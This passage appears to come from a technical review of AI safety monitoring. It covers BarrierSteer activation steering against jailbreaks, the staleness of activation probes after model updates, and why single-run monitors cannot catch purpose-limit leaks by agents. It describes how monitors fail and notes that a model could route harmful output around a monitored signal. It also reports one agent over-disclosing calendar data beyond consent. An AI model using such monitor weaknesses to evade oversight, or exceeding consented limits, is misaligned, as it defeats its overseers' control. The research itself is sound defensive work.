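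With copied labels, the harmless opening of a harmful answer counts as unsafe, and BarrierSteer, unlike Anthropic's probe, gives those tokens full weight in training. A negative *b* is therefore closer to a prediction that the classifier will label the finished answer unsafe, and doesn't show that the text so far is harmful. Such a prediction can be useful because a correction works best before the harmful part begins. The share of training tokens labelled unsafe also differs greatly between models, at 54% for Ministral-8B and 4% for Llama-2-7B.

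### The correction

Let *h*ₜ be the activation at the current token and *h*ₜ₋₁ the one at the previous token. BarrierSteer leaves *h*ₜ alone if every barrier is zero or more. Otherwise it treats the change between the two tokens as the planned movement and looks for the closest movement *u* that satisfies the barrier condition. With one barrier, a time step of 1 and a threshold of 0, the paper's equation 1 is:

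minimise ‖*u* − (*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁)‖² subject to ∇*b*(*h*ₜ)·*u* + α*b*(*h*ₜ) ≥ 0

The gradient ∇*b* points in the direction in which *b* rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. The corrected activation, *h*ₜ₋₁ + *u*, replaces *h*ₜ.

The problem has a closed-form solution, so the server can calculate *u* directly without searching for it:

*u* = (*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁) + λ∇*b*(*h*ₜ)

λ = max(0, −[∇*b*(*h*ₜ)·(*h*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁) + α*b*(*h*ₜ)] / ‖∇*b*(*h*ₜ)‖²)

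The linear case, in which the boundary is flat, shows what this does. There, ∇*b*·*u* is exactly the change in *b* since the previous token, and equation 1 requires that change to be at least −α*b*(*h*ₜ). With a strength of 0.5:

| *b* at the previous token | *b* now, uncorrected | Change, uncorrected | Smallest change allowed | *b* after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −3 | +1 | 2 |
| −1 | −0.1 | +0.9 | +0.05 | −0.1 |

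In the first row, the activation was inside and would have moved out. The rule requires *b* to rise by 0.5 × 2 = 1 from its previous value of 1, so *b* ends at 2 and the activation is further inside than before. In the second row, *b* is already rising faster than the rule requires, so the activation doesn't change and stays outside. An activation cap would have moved both activations straight to the boundary, at 0.

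With a flat boundary, an activation that was inside at the previous token always ends up inside, because the rule then requires *b* to increase. This can fail with a curved boundary. For example, if an activation has a single entry and *b*(*h*) = 1 − *h*², the safe region runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the entry was −0.9 at the previous token and would now be 2. At 2, *b* is −3 and its gradient is −4, so equation 1 requires −4*u* − 1.5 ≥ 0, and the closest permitted movement is −0.375. The corrected entry is −0.9 − 0.375 = −1.275, which is outside the safe region. The correction fails because the rule uses the gradient at 2 to choose a movement that starts from −0.9, and with a curved boundary the gradients at two points can have opposite directions.

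### Merging several barriers

An operator may want separate barriers for, say, privacy and violence. Solving equation 1 with many constraints is slow, so BarrierSteer normally merges them into one:

*B*(*h*) = −(1/κ) ln(the sum over *k* of exp(−κ*b*ₖ(*h*)))

*B* is never larger than the smallest *b*ₖ, so if *B* is zero or more, every barrier is too. A larger κ brings *B* closer to the smallest barrier. If two barriers have values of 1 and 0.2, *B* is 0.20 when κ is 10 but −0.17 when κ is 1. At κ = 1, the merged rule therefore classifies the activation as unsafe even though it satisfies both original rules. Merging makes the rule stricter, which can cause unnecessary interventions.

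Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen2-1.5B, one for each category of harm in the WildGuardMix dataset. Without steering, 22.8% of answers were harmful. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and merging all 14 reduced it to 0.9%. Enforcing only the two most violated barriers at each token left 10.6% of answers harmful, more than with any single barrier.

The low merged figure may partly reflect a stronger correction. This test used a κ of 0.01. With 14 barriers at exactly zero, *B* would then be about −264, and because the size of the correction depends on *B*, the rule would require a very large change. When κ was 5, the harmful rate was 9.0%. The test measured only harmful answers, so it does not show how often such a strong correction would spoil answers to harmless requests.

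The barrier trained only on copyright cut the harmful rate across all 14 categories to 5.7%. It evidently learned something about harmful requests in general, so, as with GAVEL's elements, its name doesn't reliably describe what it detects.

### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem says that the region where *B* is zero or more is locally forward invariant, and that outside it the violation shrinks exponentially. Three conditions have to hold before this implies anything about a model's answers:

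- The learned barrier captures the intended property, so that activations inside the region lead to acceptable text.
- The simple model of movement is a fair approximation. BarrierSteer assumes that an activation moves smoothly from its previous position and that the correction can steer it freely.
- The run starts inside the region.

A jailbreak prompt may violate the third condition before the model generates its first token. The theorem then guarantees only a gradual return toward the safe region. At a strength of 0.1, the violation would shrink by about 10% per token and take seven tokens to halve. At 0.01, halving would take 69 tokens. Because the violation shrinks by a fixed proportion, it would never reach zero.

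### From continuous time to tokens

The barrier condition limits a rate of change at every instant, while BarrierSteer acts once per token. Robots have a similar problem because their computers check sensors at intervals. The earlier condition allows a robot 4 metres from the wall to approach it at 2 metres per second. If the computer keeps that speed for three seconds before checking again, the robot will hit the wall after two.

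Control engineers deal with this in several ways. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) tightens the condition with a margin that grows with the time between checks and with how fast the system can change. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, found less restrictive conditions that still keep the system inside the safe region. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) requires safety only at the moments when the computer checks.

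That weaker goal would be enough for a language model, which has no activations between one token and the next. But the size of the jumps still matters, and a proper margin would require limits on how far an activation can move in one token and how sharply the barrier can bend. Tran and colleagues instead assume that their approximation is good over one step. Even in the linear case, the discrete rule does not quite achieve the theorem's rate. Suppose *b* was −1 and would now be −0.7 without steering, again with a strength of 0.5. Equation 1 requires a rise of 0.35 from −1, which leaves *b* at −0.65, but the exponential bound requires at least −0.61.

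A more basic difference is that a robot's next position starts from wherever the controller left it, whereas a transformer computes the layer 20 activation for the next token afresh from the layers below, which a correction at layer 20 doesn't change. The correction can affect the next layer 20 activation only by changing which token the model picks. If the model picks the same token it would have picked without the correction, the next activation at that layer is also the same. BarrierSteer can correct that activation too, because it checks every token.

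The comparison with continuous motion works better across layers. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain that a residual network, in which each layer adds something to its input, has the same form as a standard step-by-step method for solving a differential equation. With enough layers that each add little, the two can match as closely as desired. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, build on this by treating depth as time. Their controller alters the first token's vector to keep a toxicity score for the last token at a set distance from its limit. They state that their guarantees apply to an idealised model and the score, not to a deployed language model, because the idealisation leaves out separate layers and token sampling.

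### SaP, the earlier method

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) introduced the closest earlier method, SaP, short for Safety Polytope. SaP first converts an activation into a list of 16,384 numbers, most of which are pushed towards zero by training. It then learns a set of flat boundaries that together enclose a safe region. If an activation falls outside this region, SaP takes 100 small steps to search for a nearby one inside, and it repeats this for every token that needs correcting. In the paper's tests, SaP reduced the average attack success rate on Ministral-8B from 55.8% to 3.3% with almost no change in general knowledge scores. But under many attacks the steered model wrote incoherent text, which also counts as a failed attack.

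Chen and colleagues also tried steering with an ordinary neural network in place of the flat boundaries. On Ministral-8B, the network classified activations slightly more accurately than SaP (92.9% against 90.8%) but evidently gave worse steering directions. One attack that searches for effective character strings still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 2% for SaP.

### Results on four models

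Tran and colleagues compared the two methods on four models. They used the nine attacks from training, applied to the 80 behaviours they had kept back, and a tenth that adapts its prompts to the defended model. The table gives attack success rates:

| Model | Nine fixed attacks: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 70% | 67% | 53% |
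| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 62% | 63% | 25% |

SaP did worse here than in its developers' tests, which Tran and colleagues attribute to their stricter separation of training and test behaviours. BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks. Its results against the adaptive attack were much less consistent, and on Gemma-2-9B they varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 23 points.

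The curved boundary explains only part of the advantage over SaP. With BarrierSteer's correction but flat barriers, the harmful rate in the 14-category test was 2.9%, compared with 0.9% with curved barriers. The form of the correction matters too. On Gemma-2-9B, the researchers used the same learned barriers to decide when to intervene but replaced the computed correction with a preset steering operation. Depending on the operation, 12.5% or 18.2% of the fixed attacks still succeeded.

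The paper says these results use a strength of 0.01, but its more detailed figures show that three of the four models match a strength of 0.1, with only Qwen2-1.5B at 0.01. The difference is large. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 61% of the time on Ministral-8B and 73% on Gemma-2-9B, slightly more often than with no defence. An operator would therefore have to tune the strength for each model, and Qwen2-1.5B shows what a stronger setting can cost:

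| Strength on Qwen2-1.5B | Adaptive attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62% | 28% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 37.8% |

At the strengths used in the main comparison, BarrierSteer did little damage to the models' abilities. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 0.6 to 4 percentage points, and general knowledge scores fell by less than 2 points. The exception was school maths on Qwen2-1.5B, where the score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. It fell about as much at a tenth of that strength, and SaP and two fixed steering methods had similar scores. The cause may therefore be something in the shared test setup rather than the size of the corrections.

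BarrierSteer is also much faster than SaP. Correcting one token took 2.4 milliseconds with BarrierSteer and 191 with SaP. Generating a whole set of answers with Qwen2-1.5B took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP.

### How much a conditional guarantee is worth

The robot's guarantee has conditions too, but people can test its distance sensor and its brakes separately. BarrierSteer's theorem separates the learned barrier from the correction in the same way. Researchers can improve either one, or add a barrier for a newly discovered harm, without retraining the language model.

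A margin can also compensate for an error of known size. Singh and colleagues consider a smooth approximation of a toxicity classifier, whose score differs from the original's by at most, say, 0.1. If the controller keeps the approximation's score 0.3 from the limit, the original classifier's score stays at least 0.2 from it.

The objection is that the theorem's conditions already assume most of what safety requires. If an operator knew that *b* was negative whenever an answer was going wrong, and early enough to act, a monitor could prevent the harm by stopping the answer. The theorem would add only a way for the model to keep writing. Singh and colleagues bound the gap between two classifiers, but nobody can bound the gap between *b* and harm this way, because harm has no reference score to compare with. Tran and colleagues largely accept this. They say BarrierSteer gives no worst-case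 guarantee, and that later layers and sampling can still turn an acceptable activation into harmful text. They called for "rigorous theoretical guarantees" in an earlier abstract, but in the one listed by ICML, a machine learning conference, the guarantees hold only if the barriers capture the intended property.

The objection seems right about the theorem, which adds little to what the experiments show more directly about a deployed model. It weakens the method less, since a correction can work well without a proof, and this one did against fixed attacks. The adaptive attack is harder to interpret, because a harmful answer could mean that the barrier missed the harm or that the correction failed to bring the activation inside the safe region. Recording *b* after every correction would distinguish the two. If *b* were zero or more when the answer was harmful, the barrier would need improving,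 and if *b* were still negative, the correction would need to be stronger or more accurate.

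## Activation monitors after a model update

A Linux program reads a file by making a system call, a numbered request to the kernel. On 64-bit PCs, call number 0 means "read", and the kernel's developers keep such numbers and their meanings the same across versions. If a software company patches the program Alice uses to read the payroll file, the new version still has to make that call, so the kernel's check works as before.

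Updating a model can change what its activations mean. A probe works only while the entries of the activation carry the same information as when researchers fitted the probe. Further training adjusts the model to improve its output, and nothing in that process keeps a layer's activations in the form the probe needs.

### Which updates make probes stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Duan tested how much model updates affect activation monitors. He trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models.

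Some of the updates quantized a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others fine-tuned it, training it further on general instructions, on refusing harmful requests or on removing personal information. Duan used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. An operator can keep the extra weights separate, merge them into the originals, or train them on top of a quantized model (QLoRA). Testing the updates across several layers, with several copies of each probe, gave 2,520 comparisons.

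Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop:

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The damage also depended heavily on what the probe was for. These figures cover all the updates together:

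| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations (synthetic texts) | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Requests to refuse, among harmless ones that sound similar | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

Duan suggests that the presence of personal details is a finer distinction than harmfulness, so training displaces it more easily. The information usually survives, though. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases he checked.

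*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports a more extreme case of the same pattern. Probe performance on a model that was still training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps, and a simple map between the old and new activations restored it completely.

### Predicting and repairing the damage

Duan also tried to predict the drops before testing the updated model, using facts such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's earlier accuracy. He scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if they put all the cases in the right order. For a family of updates absent from the predictor's training data, the correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For an unseen model, the predictor did little better than the averages (0.67 against 0.64), though this result is hard to interpret because the benchmark has only two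 models. The predictor is accurate enough to help choose which probes to test first, but all of them still need to be tested.

Duan repaired stale probes by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. The old probe then read the mapped activations. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all 111 without new labels or retraining. The operator needs the old model, or its stored activations, to fit the map.

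Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its loss or rose above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard. The probes for personal information far exceeded it, reaching 0.853 to 0.861 after repair, compared with 0.855 before the update.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank, not on where the threshold is. Suppose a probe flags anything that scores 3 or more:

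| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt | What the probe flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 4 | 2 | The harmful prompt |
| If the update adds 1.5 to every score | 5.5 | 3.5 | Both |
| If the update subtracts 1.5 from every score | 2.5 | 0.5 | Neither |

The harmful prompt ranks higher in every row, so AUROC stays the same while the monitor becomes useless.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran 18 tests of frozen guardrail probes on 16 public model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model. After the update, the false-alarm rate had at least doubled in ten tests and fallen by more than half in one.

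The largest rise in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts, came when a probe moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. AUROC fell by only 0.006. A service with a million harmless prompts a day would go from about 10,000 false alarms to about 151,000. In the test where the false alarm rate fell, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught dropped from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. Under Duan's criteria, none of the 18 probes would have counted as stale.

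Eight of the ten rises were in a group of nine tests that mostly replaced a base model with its chat version, a bigger change than most operators would make while a monitor is running. The rate doubled or halved in three of the other nine tests, which mostly updated models that could already chat. The groups also differed in how the models received their prompts, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

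Resetting the threshold is easy. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them reached. In the nine tests of this method, the average false-alarm rate came within 2% of its target. Mapping the activations back, as Duan did, was much less reliable for keeping the rate on target. With one kind of map, the rate stayed off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another kind it did so in 13 of 27. An operator who repairs a probe with a map should therefore still check the threshold.

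Resetting the threshold does not restore the detection rate. On Mistral-7B, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset.

Safety training may degrade safety monitors more than other training does. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on different datasets, the two safety datasets caused threshold errors 5 to 7 times as large, on a logarithmic scale, as a general instruction dataset did.

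### The tamperproof requirement

An activation monitor can meet Anderson's tamperproof requirement for its own code, weights and thresholds. As with LMSM, the network cannot overwrite them unless the operator gives it tools that can reach the monitor's files. The operator can store a cryptographic hash of those files and check before each start that they are unchanged.

Anyone who trains the network can change what its activations mean, and so change the monitor's evidence, without touching the monitor. In the Mistral-7B test, the probe and threshold were identical before and after the update, so their fingerprints would have matched. The nearest equivalent in a kernel would be an update that reassigned user numbers, so that Alice's row in the access matrix applied to somebody else.

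LMSM assumes that the model is trustworthy, but ordinary fine-tuning can cause this problem even in a trustworthy model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that training can also make activations less informative to a fixed monitor.

An operator can at least make sure that no update goes unnoticed. If the monitor's configuration includes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the operator can set the server to start only with versions on which someone has validated the monitor. The meaning of the activations then stays fixed until the next update.

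### What to check once and what to check again

If someone proves that a security automaton releases nothing after a score of 0.7, the proof holds for any sequence of scores, whichever network produces them. Measurements of a probe, however, apply only to the model that researchers tested.

| What to check | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| The code applies the rule correctly | When the code or serving engine changes | A proof, or tests like LMSM's |
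| The false-alarm rate | After every model update | Count the flags on stored harmless prompts |
| The detection rate and ranking | After every model update | Score labelled harmful and harmless prompts |
| The probe detects what its name suggests | After every model update, if possible | Vary the behaviour while keeping topic and wording similar |

An activation cap needs the same division. After an update, the cap would still hold the projection exactly at its threshold, but the direction might no longer separate the assistant from other characters.

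Counting how many stored prompts the monitor flags after an update requires no new labels and works fairly well. In Shire and Kim's test of 156 combinations of update and layer, this check caught 94% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and raised an alarm in 11% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2% of those doubled or halved cases. Quantization also needs a check, though a quick one may be enough.

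The stored prompts should resemble the service's real traffic, including its languages, because a threshold that works for English can fail for Swahili. They also need the same protection as the threshold, because anyone who can edit them can change the threshold set at the next reset.

### What persists across updates

Some probes still work after large changes to a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained to reason using a stronger model's written reasoning. On the main test set, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

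This happened even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe responds only to movement along its weight vector, so much of a rotation can have no effect on it. Tsatsos found that the angle was a poor guide to whether a probe still worked, which is another reason to test the probe itself.

Tsatsos's results look much better than Duan's, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Tsatsos chose the layer where unsafe prompts were easiest to separate, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers. Duan's figures also include the fragile probes for personal information, which account for 360 of his 768 big drops. Shire and Kim's LoRA tests also showed smaller falls in AUROC than Duan's, and they could not identify the cause either.

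The later stages of training seem to move activations less than the step from a base model to a chat model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the directions of probes that detect whether a model is being tested, at successive training stages of the OLMo models. The directions from the three stages after basic training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with each other, but 0.72 with the base model's direction for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. In Shire and Kim's tests, four late training steps each changed the false-alarm rate by less than a quarter.

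How an update affects a probe also depends on which internal states the probe reads. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how training changes a model's judgment of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In two models, he copied internal states between versions to locate the change. From the middle layers on, the change was in the states after the text, where the model processes the question and forms its answer, not in the states of the text itself.

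Duan's figures fit this. In a small comparison, probes on the model's response lost 0.082 of AUROC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030. A monitor for harmful requests may therefore degrade less after an update than one for deceptive answers. Unfortunately, the monitor for harmful requests is also easier to replace, since a separate text classifier can read the user's request without access to activations.

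### What a stable interface would require

One way to build an interface is to translate activations between models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted maps between six models using 600 unlabelled sentences. For several properties of the prompt, the transferred probes kept 94 to 99.5% of their advantage over chance. But AUROC for predicting whether a model would change its answer to please the user fell from 0.82 to 0.62 with one kind of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 with another. Maps that fitted the 600 sentences more closely transferred probes less well, so a good fit does not show that the monitor still works. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe when the original labelled texts are available.

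In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid a fitted map by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) and an anchor's activation is (0.6, 0.8). The angle between them is 53 degrees. If an update rotates the space by a quarter turn, they become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). A probe that reads the first entry of the activation would now get 0 instead of 1, but the angle would still be 53 degrees.

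Probes on these angles held up better than ordinary probes after fine-tuning. However, real updates do more than rotate the activation space, and the method can fail badly between models. A probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct scored about 0.52, close to chance, when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained directly on that model scored about 0.79.

A developer could instead train the model to keep certain information readable. Dingeto's method, RECAP, trains small classifiers together with the model and rewards the model when they can detect chosen content from a particular layer. On a model with 160 million parameters, newly trained probes detected chosen words with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The model became only slightly worse at predicting text. In one version, the classifiers met their training target by always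 predicting "absent", which made nothing more readable, so a developer has to check the result with independent probes.

RECAP keeps information readable, but the same probe may not be able to read it after an update, because the classifiers change along with the model. For a stable interface, developers would have to keep the layer, the directions and the scale of the scores fixed, and test every new version against them before release. They would also need to agree on test cases for what each score means, since "harmful" has no definition as exact as "read this file".

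Even then, a model could bypass the interface, unlike a program, which has to make a system call to get the payroll file. The model could keep a perfectly readable signal of harm at layer 24 and still write harmful text through computation that never uses that signal. Preventing this would require the model's output to depend on the same numbers that the monitor reads, and none of these methods guarantees that.

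## Purpose limits: violations visible only across two runs

Some violations do not show in any single run, so a probe that reads one run at a time will miss them, even if it still works after every update. Pandey, Jain and colleagues give an example in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, where a user asks an AI scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may tell her colleagues when she is free or busy, but the times it offers must not depend on why she is busy.

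Suppose slots 10 and 11 are free and another slot is taken. The assistant offers slot 10 if the taken slot holds an ordinary meeting and slot 11 if it holds a confidential interview. Both offers are true and helpful, but a colleague who knows the pattern can infer from an offer of slot 11 that the user has an interview.

### Policies on sets of runs

A trace property is a set of allowed runs. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) defined a hyperproperty as a set of allowed systems, where each system is the set of all its runs. One of their examples limits the average response time over all runs to one second. A slow run is acceptable under this policy if enough other runs are fast, so examining that run alone can't show whether the system violates the policy.

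A hyperproperty is 2-safety if two finite runs are enough to prove any violation. The standard example is noninterference, which says that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. If a deterministic program prints 7 when its secret is 42, as in the earlier example, and 8 when only the secret has changed, those two runs prove a violation that no further run can undo.

Violations of other policies take more than two runs to show. Suppose a system splits a secret into five shares and must never output all five across its runs. If each run outputs one share, it takes five runs to show a violation. For some hyperproperties, no finite number of runs is enough. One version of noninterference for nondeterministic systems requires that, for any two runs, a particular third run is also possible. An observer who has not seen the third run cannot rule out seeing it later.

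### The purpose condition

Strict noninterference would stop the scheduling assistant from working, because the user's free times are private information too. Pandey and colleagues therefore separate what the assistant may reveal from what it may only read:

| Symbol | Meaning | For the scheduling assistant |
|---|---|---|
| low(*t*) | The declared purpose and other public inputs in run *t* | The request for a meeting time |
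| hi(*t*) | The sensitive context the agent may read | The full calendar |
| *D* | The part of that context the purpose authorises | Which slots are free |
| obs(*t*) | What the agent discloses | Its message to colleagues |
| α | The parts of the disclosure that matter to the policy | The slots offered, any reason given, the level of detail and the recipient |

The condition applies to every pair of runs *t* and *t*′ of the system:

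If low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then α(obs(*t*)) = α(obs(*t*′)).

In other words, if two runs start from the same request and the same free slots, they must make the same offer. Someone has to choose *D* and α, which can take a lot of judgment in a real workflow. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies a similar idea, which it calls noninterference with permitted leakage, to agents.

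### Why monitors of single runs find nothing

The central theorem says that a monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects no violation of the purpose condition. The proof is short:

1. Take any run *t*, and imagine a system whose only possible run is *t*.
2. The condition then compares *t* only with itself. The two offers are identical, so the system complies.
3. If a monitor flagged *t*, it would be raising a false alarm about this system. A monitor that never raises false alarms therefore cannot flag *t*.
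4. Since *t* could be any run, the monitor flags nothing.

The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor makes its decisions, so a more capable model in the same role would have the same limit. It does assume a strict standard, that the monitor must avoid false alarms whichever system produced the run. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to detect these violations can accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with many different calendars, or compare runs while the agent is working.

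How much a monitor gains by accepting false alarms depends on how unusual the violating runs look. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) applies a classical bound, under which a monitor that reads one run has a balanced accuracy of at most ½ + ½TV. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if compliant and violating runs look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. If a service gives a customer somebody else's address, and that address looks like any other, no monitor of single runs can beat 50%. A monitor could reach 100% if the service gave a blood group where the address should be. Slots 10 and 11 both look like ordinary offers, so the assistant's leak is probably closer to the case of the wrong address.

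### Agents that choose at random

This condition is too strict for language models, which usually sample their answers. An assistant that ignored the reasons and chose at random between slots 10 and 11 would sometimes make different offers in two otherwise identical runs, even though its offers revealed nothing about the reasons. For random agents, Pandey and colleagues instead require the probabilities of the offers to be independent of the hidden reason, given the request and the free slots.

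A check of which outputs are possible can miss a leak. In an example adapted from Clarkson and Schneider, a system outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, each a third of the time. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, but the output matches the secret two-thirds of the time.

The theorem for random agents assumes that the monitor has the request, the authorised view of the calendar and the disclosure from one run. It does not have the hidden reason, the agent's probabilities, or runs with other reasons. If the agent offers slot 11, it may have chosen the slot by tossing a coin, or it may offer that slot only when there is an interview. The monitor's evidence is the same in both cases, so any fixed decision is wrong for one of these agents.

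Comparing many runs helps but gives only statistical evidence, because for any given number of runs, some leaks are too small to detect. *PACE* (2026) states a looser requirement for agents, which allows a change in a secret to make the outputs distinguishable up to a bound δ. It uses this requirement as a standard for comparison and does not claim to enforce it.

### Tests of judges, guardrails and agents

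Pandey and colleagues had nine language models approve or block each of the assistant's actions in ten versions of the scheduling case, run three times each. Eight models never blocked an action in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked at least one action in 3 of the 30 trials with a leak, but also in 1 of 30 trials without one. All nine models blocked an obviously forbidden email every time, so they were not simply lenient.

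When the same models received both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. The published results include no such figure for compliant pairs of runs, so they do not show how often this comparison would raise a false alarm.

Xu's tests, mostly on older models, count both kinds of mistake. Judges had to decide whether an assistant had given a user another customer's data. With one run, they averaged 50.5%. When told to imagine a second run and compare the two, they averaged 50.4%, because they usually repeated the value they had already seen. They reached 65.8% when given a real second run, and 90.0% when also given a rule for comparing the runs.

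Pandey and colleagues also surveyed six guardrails for agents. They worked out from each published design, without running the software, which of eight kinds of authorisation failure it could detect. Having a person approve each tool call covered none. Fides and SAFEFLOW, two systems that label data and track where it goes, covered seven, missing only the purpose violation, which the other four also missed.

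Label tracking doesn't help here because the assistant copies a slot number from the authorised view into its message, not the word "interview". The reason affects only its choice between two slots. A stricter system could block every message once the assistant has read the reasons, but that would also block almost every compliant message.

A separate experiment tested a failure that is visible in a single run. An agent based on Qwen3-30B had consent to share a limited amount of calendar information, and in 22 of 60 live runs its disclosures added up to more than the limit. A guard that checked each action against the purpose still left 20 failures in 60 runs, while one that kept a running total left none and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. Staying within the total is an ordinary safety property, like a daily limit on transfers, so a security automaton can enforce it. Another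 agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

It is less clear whether current agents commit the purpose violation. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 80 scheduling episodes and found no leak, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had reported a hidden signal, but when they read the raw outputs, they saw that the assistant had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to differ. An auditor who chooses α badly can therefore flag differences that the policy does not forbid.

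### What activations add

Pandey and colleagues studied monitors of tool calls. Applying their results to activations is an inference from the theorems, not one of their findings.

The theorem about single runs still holds when the record of a run includes every activation at every layer. A system with only one possible run cannot violate the purpose condition, because that run can only be compared with itself. A monitor that never raises false alarms therefore cannot flag any run. Activations record in detail what the network computed from this calendar, but the purpose condition also depends on what it would have offered if the calendar had been different.

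The theorem about random agents assumes that the monitor cannot read the hidden reason. An activation monitor often could, because the model has read the calendar and a probe might detect "interview". But this would show only that the information is present, so a rule that stopped the assistant whenever a probe could read the reason would also stop many compliant runs. The proof still works for a monitor that has the activations but doesn't know which network produced them, because two networks can have the same activations on one calendar and behave differently on another.

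A monitor may do much better if some false alarms are acceptable. Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors on a very similar question, whether a model would have answered differently without a user's hint, and the monitors were accurate. But the training labels came from running the model again beforehand without the hint and comparing the two runs. The monitors generalised from those comparisons with some errors.

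By contrast, a monitor that has the network's weights can change "interview" to "ordinary meeting", rerun the exact network that produced the first run, and compare the offers.

### Rerunning the model

Schneider's analysis does not cover monitors that rerun the model, and he left open how much more a monitor could enforce if it had information about alternative runs. Clarkson and Schneider partly answer this question. They treat *k* copies of a system, running side by side, as one larger system, and prove that any *k*-safety hyperproperty of the original is an ordinary safety property of the larger system. In principle, a security automaton could therefore watch two copies of the assistant and reject the pair when their offers differ.

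Patching experiments, like the one that changed "Rome" to "Paris", also belong outside Schneider's class, because they produce a second, partial run.

If the model always picks the most likely token, and rounding does not vary between runs, one pair of runs with different offers proves a violation. A pair with the same offer does not prove compliance, because ten busy slots with five possible reasons each give almost 9.8 million versions of the calendar to compare. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) notes more generally that a monitor given several runs may detect violations but cannot establish that the system complies, because there may be runs it has not observed.

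A monitor that cannot rerun the system has to wait for suitable pairs of runs to occur. *Constraint-Based Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Hahn, Stenger and Tentrup, 2019) notes that the monitor must store earlier runs, because each new run has to be compatible with all of them. A monitor like this would probably find few useful pairs for a scheduling assistant, since two real calendars rarely have exactly the same free slots.

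The monitor can avoid trying every reason by replacing each one with the word "busy" and running the model on that calendar as a fixed reference. If every offer matches the reference offer for the same request and free slots, then any two offers for that request and those slots also match each other, so the monitor needs only one extra run per request.

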